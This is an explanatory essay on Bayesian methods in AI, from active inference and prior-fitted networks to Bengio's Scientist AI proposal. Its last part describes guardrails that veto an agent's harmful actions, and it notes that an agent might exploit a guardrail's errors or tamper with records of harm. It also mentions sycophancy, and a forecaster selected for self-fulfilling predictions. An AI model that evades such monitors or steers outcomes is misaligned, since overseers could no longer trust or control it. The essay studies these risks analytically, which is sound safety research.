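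Some developers think that good prompts and hand-made workflows are enough. Papamarkou and colleagues agree that these often work in short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that the lack of an explicit probability model holds them back. They expect a Bayesian controller to show its advantage in longer tasks with higher stakes and more tools. Other developers prefer reinforcement learning or methods that guard against the worst case, neither of which needs a posterior. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that a posterior helps a system decide whether a question is worth asking and when to call an expert. They add that even if language models themselves became Bayesian, the controller would still need to consider the resources its actions use and the outcomes they lead to.

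The argument is plausible, and the proposal requires much less of a language model than reasoning like a Bayesian would. But Papamarkou and colleagues present their examples as starting points for design and report no comparison with an ordinary workflow. Pathfinder's developers had such comparisons, and the early results changed their minds about which method to use.

### Active inference

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from a theory of the brain, is a rival principle that covers action as well as belief. It tells an agent to minimize a quantity called variational free energy. For hypotheses h, data D and the agent's beliefs q, this is

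$$F[q] = \sum_h q(h)\,\log\frac{q(h)}{P(h,D)} = D\big(q \,\|\, P(h \mid D)\big) - \log P(D)$$

In the second form, the first term is the KL divergence from the agent's beliefs to the posterior. This divergence is never negative, so the free energy can't fall below −log P(D), the "surprisal" of the data. The free energy reaches this minimum only when the agent's beliefs equal the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

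In the factory, the surprisal of an alarm is −ln 0.0981, or 2.32 nats. An agent that believes a fault is 50% likely after the alarm has a free energy of 2.87 nats, while one that believes the correct 9.2% has 2.32. The first form of the equation uses only the probabilities of the two ways an alarm can happen, 0.009 and 0.0891. An agent can therefore compare possible beliefs without calculating P(D), a sum that has too many terms to compute in big problems.

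Minimizing free energy saves computation when the program considers only beliefs of a convenient form, but the result may then be far from the posterior. A common restriction is to treat unknown quantities as independent. Suppose exactly one of two parts is broken, and each is equally likely to be the broken one. Independent beliefs of 50% about each part would give a probability of one quarter to both being broken, which is impossible, so their free energy is infinite. Under this restriction, an agent that minimizes free energy exactly becomes certain that one particular part is broken, even though it has a 50% chance of being wrong.

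De Vries regards free energy as more fundamental than Bayes' rule, which he treats as the special case with no restriction on the beliefs. He also argues that free energy measures a model's fit together with the amount of computation required. This second claim is doubtful because the divergence measures how inaccurate the beliefs are. A program that reaches them in a second has the same free energy as one that takes a year. De Vries doesn't report any benchmark comparisons with other methods.

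An active inference agent chooses actions by minimizing expected free energy, which is lower for actions expected to bring more information or more preferred outcomes. It represents preferences as probabilities, so it treats an outcome it dislikes as improbable. It seeks information for its own sake, whereas in Pathfinder information has value only if it could change a decision.

In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) tested such an agent in a simulated game. Each round has three balls, each red, green or blue, and the agent can look at only one at a time. It then names a colour and learns whether it was correct. If the centre ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the left ball's colour, and if it is blue, the right ball's colour. The agent has to work out this rule. Even an agent that knows the rule and has found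 the answer still looks at the remaining ball, just to learn its colour.

The agent that had to discover the rule started with 81 candidates and chose actions partly to learn which one was true. It adopted a rule once the odds in its favour passed e¹⁶, or about 9 million to 1. In 64 simulated games, it needed an average of 19.4 rounds. When Friston and colleagues made it choose actions without considering what it could learn about the rules and the model's parameters, the average rose to 28.5. When it also ignored what it could learn about the colours of the balls, it failed to find the rule within 64 rounds in about half of the games.

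The experiment shows that choosing informative actions saves trials in this game, but it compares the agent only with weakened versions of itself. Friston and colleagues were inspired by ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. They say that they address only a small part of that challenge, because their agent already knows everything about its game except what counts as a correct answer. There are 2⁴³² ways to decide which situations count as correct, and before the agent began, Friston and colleagues cut them to 81 by assuming that the colour of one ball determines which ball to copy.

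In one of 64 games, the agent adopted a wrong rule after six rounds. Friston and colleagues describe this as jumping to conclusions, which they say is always possible. But an exact Bayesian using the same threshold would make this mistake in fewer than one game in 100,000 when the true rule is one of 81 equally probable candidates. The mistake therefore suggests that the agent's odds of 9 million to 1 were not the real posterior odds. The agent updates an average of all the candidate rules and scores each one afterwards, which Friston and colleagues call an approximation to inferring the rule directly.

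## Training a network to approximate the rule

The agent in that game used an approximation to Bayes' rule that people had worked out in advance. Engineers can also train a neural network to approximate the rule, by generating many example problems and training the network to predict the answers, without writing Bayes' rule into the code. In the factory example, a network that learned from past machines had its lowest average penalty when it predicted the posterior. The same argument applies to harder problems, in which the network must draw conclusions from a dataset it has never seen.

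### What log loss rewards

Take a coin with an unknown chance of heads, θ. Suppose the prior is uniform, so every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. A particular series with 7 heads and 3 tails has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³, and the posterior predictive for the next toss is

$$P(\text{heads} \mid 7 \text{ of } 10) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{8}(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{7}(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta} = \frac{8}{12}$$

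The answer is 67% rather than 70% because the prior pulls it slightly towards one half. After h heads in n tosses, the answer is (h + 1)/(n + 2), as if the reasoner had seen one extra head and one extra tail.

A program can simulate millions of coins. For each coin, it picks a random θ, tosses the coin 11 times and gives a network the first ten results. The network then outputs a probability of heads on the last toss. The penalty is again logarithmic (engineers call it log loss). The network is never given θ. But two thirds of the simulated coins that land heads 7 times in the first ten tosses land heads on the eleventh, so the network's best answer for them is 2/3, which gives an average penalty of 0.918 bits. Answering 70% raises the average penalty by 0.004 bits, and answering 50% raises it by 0.082 bits. These increases are exactly the KL divergences of those answers from the posterior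 predictive.

In general, if x is the data the network has seen and y is the next observation,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where p is the posterior predictive and q is the network's answer. The first term is the entropy that remains even for a perfect reasoner, so training can't reduce it. The second term is zero only if the network gives the posterior predictive for every x that can occur. The best possible predictor is therefore Bayesian for whatever prior generated the training data.

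*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that test whether real networks get close to this minimum. Networks trained on simulated coins gave the same predictions as the exact calculation. In a harder test, the coins' chance of heads changed at unannounced moments, so the network had to detect each change and restart its estimate. Over 256 tosses, the trained networks' total log loss differed from the exact method's by only about 0.01 nats.

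### Prior-data fitted networks

The argument applies beyond coins because an engineer can simulate almost anything. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a general method called prior-data fitted networks. Suppose a hospital has a table with one row per patient, several columns of measurements and a last column for the outcome.

1. The engineer chooses a prior by writing a program that generates artificial tables. The program might pick a random curve, or a small neural network with random weights, and use it to compute the outcomes from the measurements.
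2. The program runs a very large number of times, and each run produces a new table.
3. The engineer hides some of the outcomes in each table and trains a transformer to predict them from the other rows, using log loss.
4. The hospital gives the trained network its real table, plus a new patient whose outcome nobody knows. The network returns a probability for each possible outcome in a single pass, with its weights unchanged.

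Older approximations usually need a formula for the probability of the data under each hypothesis. This method needs only a program that can produce samples, so the prior can be too complicated to write as an equation. Müller and colleagues also removed the signals that mark the order of a transformer's inputs, so shuffling the rows of a table does not change the answer.

A test of the method used Gaussian processes, a family of priors over smooth curves for which the exact posterior predictive is known. Given two points on a curve, the network's predictions and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved as the network trained on more artificial data sets. No exact formula exists when the smoothness and scale of the curves are also unknown. In that case, the network had a lower log loss than two standard approximations, and it answered over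 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other. These comparisons exclude training time, but the network needs training only once for each prior.

TabPFN, a series of networks for tables, grew out of this work. Its first version handled 1,000 rows, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version from September 2026 that handles a million. The company tested it on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets from fields such as finance and health care (*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). TabPFN-3.5 scored 84 points higher than TabFM, a rival pretrained network, on the Elo scale used in chess, which means it is expected to win about 62% of comparisons between them. It scored 130 points higher than AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many conventional models, and took a fifth of the time.

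These are the developer's own results, and they measure accuracy on real tables, for which nobody has a reference posterior. A high rank can therefore come from a close approximation, a well-chosen prior, or both. Prior Labs adjusted its prior to suit tables with many columns or grouped rows. Conventional neural networks, tuned for each data set, still did best on large tables and on new rows that differed from the training rows because they came from a later period or from a new group, such as a hospital missing from the training data. TabPFN-3.5 matched them on later periods and new groups for tables with up to 100,000 rows.

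### Training on the output of random programs

The training data determine the prior, so an engineer could try to make the prior as broad as possible by training on the outputs of random programs run on a universal machine. These outputs follow Solomonoff's prior, so a perfect network trained on enough of them would match his uncomputable predictor.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a limited version of this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, stopped each one after 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict its output of at most 256 symbols. Because most random programs print something uninteresting, they chose the instructions less randomly, which produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They also proved that the resulting prior is still universal if every program keeps some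 chance of being chosen.

The larger networks predicted the outputs better, and all of them beat a benchmark based on Solomonoff's prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues computed this benchmark from the probability of the program that produced each output. The negative logarithm of that probability is an upper limit on the ideal predictor's total penalty. The ideal penalty may be far lower, because many other programs print the same output, so beating the benchmark doesn't show that a network is close to the ideal. Some of what the networks learned carried over to other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, but the gain in accuracy was small. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

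They also trained networks on simpler data, in which the chance of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. An exact Bayesian method exists for this case, and the largest transformer matched it almost perfectly. This match is much stronger evidence of Bayesian prediction, though for a far narrower prior.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Developers of language models also train on log loss, though they don't simulate a prior. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues used this to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If a user writes three film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review, the model usually continues with the right label, although its weights have not changed.

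Their hypothesis was that the model performs implicit Bayesian inference. Each document in the training data has some hidden concept z, such as its topic and format, and a model that predicts the next token well has to work out which concept it is dealing with. A prompt gives it evidence of the same kind. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review from August 2026, writes the resulting prediction as an average over concepts. For a list of separate concepts it is

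$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_z p(\text{next token} \mid z)\;p(z \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose the concept "reviews with a verdict" starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 against the other concepts, and each example is 20 times more probable under it than under the others. Three examples multiply the odds by 8,000, making them 8 to 1 in its favor.

This account also implies limits on what a prompt can do. No series of examples can lead the model to a concept with a prior of zero. Genewein and colleagues point out that there may also be no prompt that keeps the posterior split between two tasks, because more evidence usually pushes it towards one of them.

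When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian should give the same answer for any order. Real language models' predictions change with the order of the examples in the prompt, and the models pass only some of the formal tests of Bayesian updating. Genewein and colleagues reply that their theory covers a network at the minimum of its log loss, which no real model reaches. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any failure could be attributed to the gap between the real model and the ideal one. The hypothesis would be more informative about a particular model if it came with a prediction of how large that gap will be.

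### Bayesian teaching

Researchers can measure the gap when a task has few enough hypotheses for exact calculation. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommended one and then learned which one the user preferred. For each feature, a user had one of five preferences: strongly or weakly favoring high values, strongly or weakly favoring low values, or not caring. That allows 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and the experiment used 624 of them, leaving out the user who cares about none of the features.

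The researchers compared the models with a Bayesian assistant, a program that starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users and updates them by Bayes' rule after every choice. Its recommendations were right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would score 33%. Gemma 2, a small model from Google, scored 37% after both one round and five, so it learned nothing about the user. Llama 3 70B did best among the language models, at 58% after five rounds, while people reached 47%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* says that models without special training often use simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

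Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models further, in two ways. Oracle teaching showed them conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user preferred. Bayesian teaching showed them conversations with the Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes. Neither method used hotel or shopping examples, but the researchers later tested the models on both. Each cell gives the percentage correct after the last round for the original model, then after oracle teaching, then after Bayesian teaching.

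| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 61 / 76 | 37 / 53 / 66 | 54 / 61 / 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 / 62 / 75 | 41 / 56 / 65 | 59 / 63 / 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 / 53 / 68 | 36 / 48 / 59 | 43 / 66 / 69 |

The Bayesian assistant makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than the oracle, which is always right, because it gives the model a much clearer signal about what to conclude from the evidence. Early in a conversation, a user's choice depends on preferences that the model can't know yet. If the evidence so far gives the three flights chances of 45%, 30% and 25%, the oracle picks the most likely flight in only 45% of such cases, while the Bayesian assistant picks it every time. In theory, oracle teaching should be enough, because the log loss on users' real choices is lowest at the posterior predictive, but the training data are limited.

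The shopping results matter most for judging whether the method is useful in practice, because they involved real products with long descriptions, for which nobody could easily write an exact Bayesian program. Training directly on shopping data worked even better, but such data may be expensive to collect.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the models with 500 people as users. The Bayesian assistant assumed that people choose according to the preferences they state, which they don't always do. In this test, the models that had learned from the assistant outperformed it, and their earlier training on text may have made them less dependent on its assumptions. The models in these experiments are small or date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers leave open whether the teaching would help models that write out their reasoning.

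### As Bayesian as their beliefs allow

A model could imitate the Bayesian assistant without having similar beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the internals of Qiu and colleagues' models to test for this. They scored each model by how often it agreed with the Bayesian assistant, regardless of whether the user agreed with the assistant. Gemma agreed with it 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after oracle teaching.

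The researchers then fitted linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the numbers inside a network. The probes recovered probabilities for the user's preferences from both trained models, and those from the Bayesian-taught model were closer to the assistant's. To check whether the models used these probabilities, the researchers overwrote part of each model's internal state with the pattern for a strong preference, such as a wish for low prices. The Bayesian-taught model then gave the recommendation that fit the altered state 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the oracle-taught model. Both figures give equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same.

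In a further test, which gives the paper its title, Tsvilodub and colleagues put the beliefs that the probes had recovered into the assistant's exact decision rule. If a model had good beliefs but used them badly, its agreement with the assistant should then rise a lot.

| Teaching | Model's own recommendations | Exact rule applied to its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 84% | 86% |
| Oracle | 69% | 78% |

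For the Bayesian-taught model, the exact rule added only two percentage points. This model therefore turns its beliefs into recommendations about as well as the exact rule would, and most of its remaining errors come from the beliefs. The oracle-taught model has worse beliefs and also doesn't fully use them when making recommendations.

This conclusion depends on the probes. As Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge, a linear formula gives only a lower bound on what a network represents. If a better probe recovered more accurate beliefs, the exact rule would do better with them, and the model would turn out to use its beliefs less well than the title claims.

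Bayesian teaching also didn't transfer the assistant's uncertainty to the model. The model gave its recommended flight a probability of 74% on average, while the assistant's choice rule gave its top choice 46%. This is probably because the assistant showed only its best guess each time. Log loss on those guesses is lowest when the model predicts each one with certainty, however unsure the assistant was. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities would have to include them in the training signal.

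### Where the approximation breaks

All of these methods can fail because a network has limited capacity and training data, and may stop training before it reaches the minimum. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that a transformer could approximate the Bayesian prediction in several settings, but less well as the number of dimensions and components in the prior increased. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a close match on a problem in which a network estimates quantities drawn from an unknown prior, but the exact answer was available for comparison only because the problem was limited to 2, 5 or 10 possible priors. A trained network also has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so the hardness results for inference still apply to it.

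A different problem arises with inputs unlike the training data, because the expected KL divergence in the formula for log loss covers only data that the training program can generate. If the program tosses each coin ten times, training does not reward sensible answers after 1,000 tosses, although the formula (h + 1)/(n + 2) still holds. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that their transformer, which had matched the exact method on sequences of 256 symbols, failed badly on sequences of 1,024. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, got worse only gradually, and the exact method works at any length. Bayes' rule therefore does not explain how a network behaves outside its training data, which depends on the network's design.

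Even a perfect approximation inherits the prior of its training data. Suppose the program that simulates coins makes 90% of them fair and draws the rest from the uniform prior. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the best prediction is now 51%. A well-trained network will predict 51% even when it is used on coins for which 67% would be right. Genewein and colleagues describe the same effect for coins whose bias changes. Networks trained on one pattern of changes predicted less accurately than they could have on another pattern. The engineer who writes the simulation can inspect this prior and replace it. A language model's prior comes from the text its developers collected, and nobody chose how much weight it gives to each hypothesis.

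A predictor can also go wrong when it starts to act. Suppose half of a group of patients have disease A and half have disease B, and doctors who know the diagnoses give each patient the matching drug, A or B. A network that learns from the prescriptions without seeing the diagnoses correctly infers that a patient who gets drug A has disease A. If the network then has to prescribe, it can't tell the patients apart, so it picks drug A half the time. When it does, it treats its own prescription as evidence and raises the probability of disease A to 100%, although the patient still has a 50% chance of having B. The network has learned to update on the doctors' actions and wrongly does the same with its own, which carries no information about the patient's disease. Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion. They think fixing it requires training in which the network sees the results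 of its own actions.

### Posteriors over a network's weights

Each of these networks has one fixed set of weights and approximates a posterior about the coin, the table or the traveller. A more literal way to make a network Bayesian is to treat the weights as the hypotheses. An engineer puts a prior on the weights w, updates it on the training data D, and averages the predictions of many networks sampled from the posterior.

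Many researchers expected this to beat a single network if only they could sample accurately enough. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues sampled as carefully as they could and found that the average often predicted worse than one network trained in the ordinary way. It did better when they sampled from

$$p_T(w \mid D) \;\propto\; \big[\,p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,\big]^{1/T}$$

with the temperature T well below 1. At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule. At T = 0.1 the data and the prior both count ten times over, so the samples crowd around the weights with the highest posterior probability. Researchers call this the cold-posterior effect. It is the opposite of what Grünwald and van Ommen found, since their remedy was to give the evidence less than its full weight.

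Laurence Aitchison proposed an explanation based on how people build image collections, which often keep only the pictures that are easy to label. Suppose three people have to agree on a label before a picture goes in, and each would call a certain picture a cat with probability 80% and a dog with probability 20%. The chance that all three say "cat" is 51%, and the chance that all three say "dog" is under 1%. A label in the finished collection therefore carries about as much evidence as three separate opinions, but the standard likelihood counts it only once. Lowering the temperature partly corrects for this undercounting.

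In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used a sampling method that needs far more computation and found that the ordinary posterior predicted well. The benefit of cooling largely disappeared when they stopped using data augmentation, which adds shifted or mirrored copies of each picture. These copies are not independent observations, so the usual likelihood describes them incorrectly. Lorenzo Noci and colleagues later showed that selective labelling, augmentation and a poor prior can each produce this benefit on its own.

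If these explanations are right, the updating was correct but the model of the data was wrong, so the effect is not a counterexample to Bayes' rule. It is still a problem for anyone who hopes the rule will guarantee good predictions. The likelihoods and priors in these experiments were standard choices, and researchers noticed their faults only when the predictions were disappointing. An engineer can choose the temperature by testing predictions on held-out data, but then the test results, rather than Bayes' rule, determine how much weight the evidence gets.

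## The Scientist AI proposal

The Scientist AI proposal is the fullest current attempt to base AI safety on an explicit principle of inference. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to make AI safe by training a network to approximate the Bayesian posterior. In *AI Scientists*, an essay on his blog, he suggested building AI that proposes scientific theories but has no goals and does not act in the world. He later founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that develops such systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Scientist AI design. Its main component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. People could question it directly or use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's actions when they are too likely to cause harm.

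### A cautious bound on harm

A guardrail has to judge whether an action will cause harm without knowing for certain how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of competing theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Each theory gives its own estimate of the probability of harm. If the guardrail averages these estimates, the other theories can outweigh a correct warning. If it always uses the highest estimate, it never underestimates the danger, but a single pessimistic theory can block every action. The paper proposes a compromise that gives a pessimistic theory more weight the better it explains the data.

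Suppose an AI agent in a factory wants to restart a machine that has just stopped, and three theories remain about why it stopped.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of injury after a restart | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sensor | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Worn belt | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Cracked flywheel | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

The products add up to about 2.1%, which is the probability of injury averaged over the theories. A guardrail that blocks actions above 10% would therefore allow the restart. The cautious rule instead uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. Here that is the cracked flywheel theory, which puts the probability of injury at 30%, so the guardrail blocks the restart.

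The rule works once the true theory has the highest posterior. Any other theory can then have a larger product only if it gives a higher probability of harm, so the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true one. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, and the true theory is on the list with a prior above 0, its posterior eventually becomes the highest and stays the highest. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes.

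An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions today affect what it sees tomorrow. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that the true theory's posterior can only fall so far by bad luck. The chance that it ever drops below a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and the theories above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

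$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i\ \text{kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

at every step.

Suppose the three theories about the machine started with equal probabilities, and the engineer wants a 90% guarantee. Then α must be below 0.1 × 1/3, or 3.3%. The flywheel theory now has a probability of 5%, so the guardrail has to keep it and use the 30% estimate. With a million equally probable theories, α would have to be below one in ten million, and the guardrail would keep almost every theory that the data had not virtually ruled out. Infra-Bayesian reasoners have the same problem when their sets of distributions are wide.

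Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten levers whose rewards depend on a hidden pattern of ten binary digits, which allows 1,024 theories. A lever explodes and ends the game if its reward exceeds a threshold, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns each, a guardrail with α near 0 blocked almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem is correct, but a 90% guarantee in this game requires an α below 0.0001, which is low enough that the guardrail blocks almost every action and the agent earns little reward.

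Keeping several theories has another advantage. The theories "this causes harm" and "this causes a record of harm" make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories. It could then block the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

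These bounds apply to the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for theories of the whole world. A trained network would have to estimate it, and one of the paper's open problems is that an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### Separating claims from facts

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how to train a network whose errors are unlikely to be dangerous. They worry that current language models acquire goals that nobody gave them. The models learn to imitate text by people who want things, deceive one another and try to stay alive, and may also imitate those drives. Later training rewards the answers that human raters prefer, which teaches the model to influence the raters. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as one result.

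The proposed remedy starts with a program that would rewrite every source in the data, before training, as statements that are definitely true or false. Bengio and colleagues call this epistemic contextualization. For example, a sentence from a Flat Earth website about the Earth accelerating upward becomes a record that the website published this claim in 2025. "Hello!" becomes a record that a certain person said hello. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs that somebody has run enter the data as facts. The Predictor can then learn that people make a claim without learning that the claim is true.

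The Predictor also has to estimate whether the claim is true. For every record that someone claimed x, training must include "x is true" among the possible explanations. Whether x is true is a latent variable, meaning that its value never appears in the data. The Predictor gives "x is true" a probability and adjusts that probability to explain the records better.

Suppose each person who writes about a food supplement has a 90% chance of saying that it prevents colds if it does, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Ten people independently write that it works, which raises the odds that it does from 1:1 to about 3.2:1. Then a trial gives a result that is 20 times more probable if the supplement doesn't work, and the odds fall to about 0.16:1. The Predictor should now give "the supplement prevents colds" a probability of 14% and "the next writer will say that it prevents colds" a probability of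 81%. A model that only predicts text is trained to estimate the second probability, but someone deciding whether to take the supplement needs the first.

A separately trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might help with a question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages its answers over several sets of proposals. The system can also show users the statements it used to reach an answer.

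This procedure doesn't guarantee that the network will use "x is true" to mean that x is true. The network might use it to mean "well-informed people believe x", which would explain most records almost as well. Bengio and colleagues reply that a real fact helps to explain measurements, logical consequences and claims in many languages, so the correct meaning should explain the data most compactly. They treat this as an assumption that developers should test, for instance by asking about the same thing as a fact and as a claim, or by translating the question. The assumption is most plausible when there are measurements, as in the supplement trial. For a person's intentions or a disputed historical event, the evidence for the correct meaning is mainly its agreement with other statements, which is weaker.

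The paper lists requirements for the program that rewrites the sources but does not provide the program itself. The program would have to decide, for example, whether a table in a medical journal is a measurement or someone's claim to have measured something. When it is unsure, it should record a claim.

### Training that ignores consequences

The Predictor should output the posterior probability of a statement, given the rewritten data and anything the user adds in the question. Bengio and colleagues require a training penalty that is zero only when every answer equals this posterior, but they don't specify one. Log loss leads to the posterior predictive for events that appear in the data, but the truth of most claims is never recorded there. Training would therefore also have to remove inconsistencies, such as giving 14% to "the supplement works" and 30% to "the supplement works and is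 cheap".

They add that the training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that it must not reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. Even a developer who cares only about accuracy can break this rule. Suppose depositors read the Predictor's forecast of whether their bank will collapse. If the forecast is 30%, a few of them withdraw their money, and the chance of a collapse is 30%. If the forecast is 99%, they all rush to withdraw, and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the 99% forecast scores better, with an average log penalty of 0.08 bits compared with 0.88 bits for the 30% forecast. A developer who released two versions and kept the more accurate one would therefore select the version that ruins the bank.

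Scientist AI avoids this by training the Predictor on a fixed set of data and using only that data to choose between versions of it. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break this requirement. The Predictor may still predict the effects of its own answers. If more than one forecast would come true once released, ordinary code outside the network chooses between them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. What happens after release may enter the data for a later Predictor, but only as ordinary records.

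Bengio and colleagues define the idea exactly by considering ways of swapping possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. The training process must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. They illustrate this symmetry with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, in a direction influenced by the released forecast. Up and down are mirror images, so a Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer just as hard towards −5. But it could steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The property therefore rules out some goals but not others, and it is difficult to test by looking at a system's answers.

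### When the guardrail withholds an answer

Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is not. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. For example, an increase in the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the log-odds by 0.69, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

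If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1, every one passes the guardrail, but together they could raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 96%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total increase acceptable over the whole period of use. They leave the design of a suitable limit on the running total to future work. They also assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false when a nurse needs a drug dose in an emergency. Such cases need a separate analysis.

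### The safety theorem

Training will stop before the Predictor reaches the exact posterior, so the Predictor might have dangerous errors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

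The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into bands, each containing those with about the same training penalty. Before training, when the weights are random, some share of each band is dangerous. Let R be the largest such share in any band, and let C be the most by which training can multiply the share in any band. Then

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C \times R$$

at every step of training. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a trillion, the bound would be 1,000, which is no help because every probability is below that anyway.

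In the proof, the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C × R. The overall share is a weighted average of the bands' shares, so it is also at most C × R. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once one assumes the limit C, so the safety argument depends on their reasons for thinking that C and R are small.

They expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved about 100 critical replies to each. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They also require training to include enough questions about harm, since a Predictor could otherwise fail on all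 of them and still have a low average penalty.

Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is invented and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number in the example is so small because the example treats mistakes as independent. All of a network's answers depend on the same weights, so one fault can cause many mistakes. Suppose 1% of the Predictors in a band rate every warm, sympathetic reply as safe, and this fault alone is enough to let all the harmful replies through. Then 1% of that band is dangerous. An appendix gives a bound that doesn't require independent mistakes and shrinks rapidly as the number of possible questions grows. That bound can also fail if training barely penalizes the harmful errors.

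Consequence-invariance is meant to keep C small, because training that never uses the effects of the answers does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by accident, for example if networks that learn quickly also tend to underestimate harm. Researchers could look for such links by testing whether gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights, predict which Predictors in a band would be dangerous. They could also search a band directly for dangerous Predictors. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

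A simpler argument in another appendix uses neither number. The Predictor approaches the exact posterior with unlimited computation, and the system is then safe if the guardrail is adequate. The theorem matters because every real training run stops before reaching that limit.

### What the argument does not cover

The definition of a dangerous Predictor uses the posterior's own estimate of harm. If a new compound is toxic but the data contain no evidence of this, the posterior probability of poisoning is low, and a Predictor that recommends the compound counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. The theorems also don't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, prompts designed to fool the system, or interactions between several Predictors.

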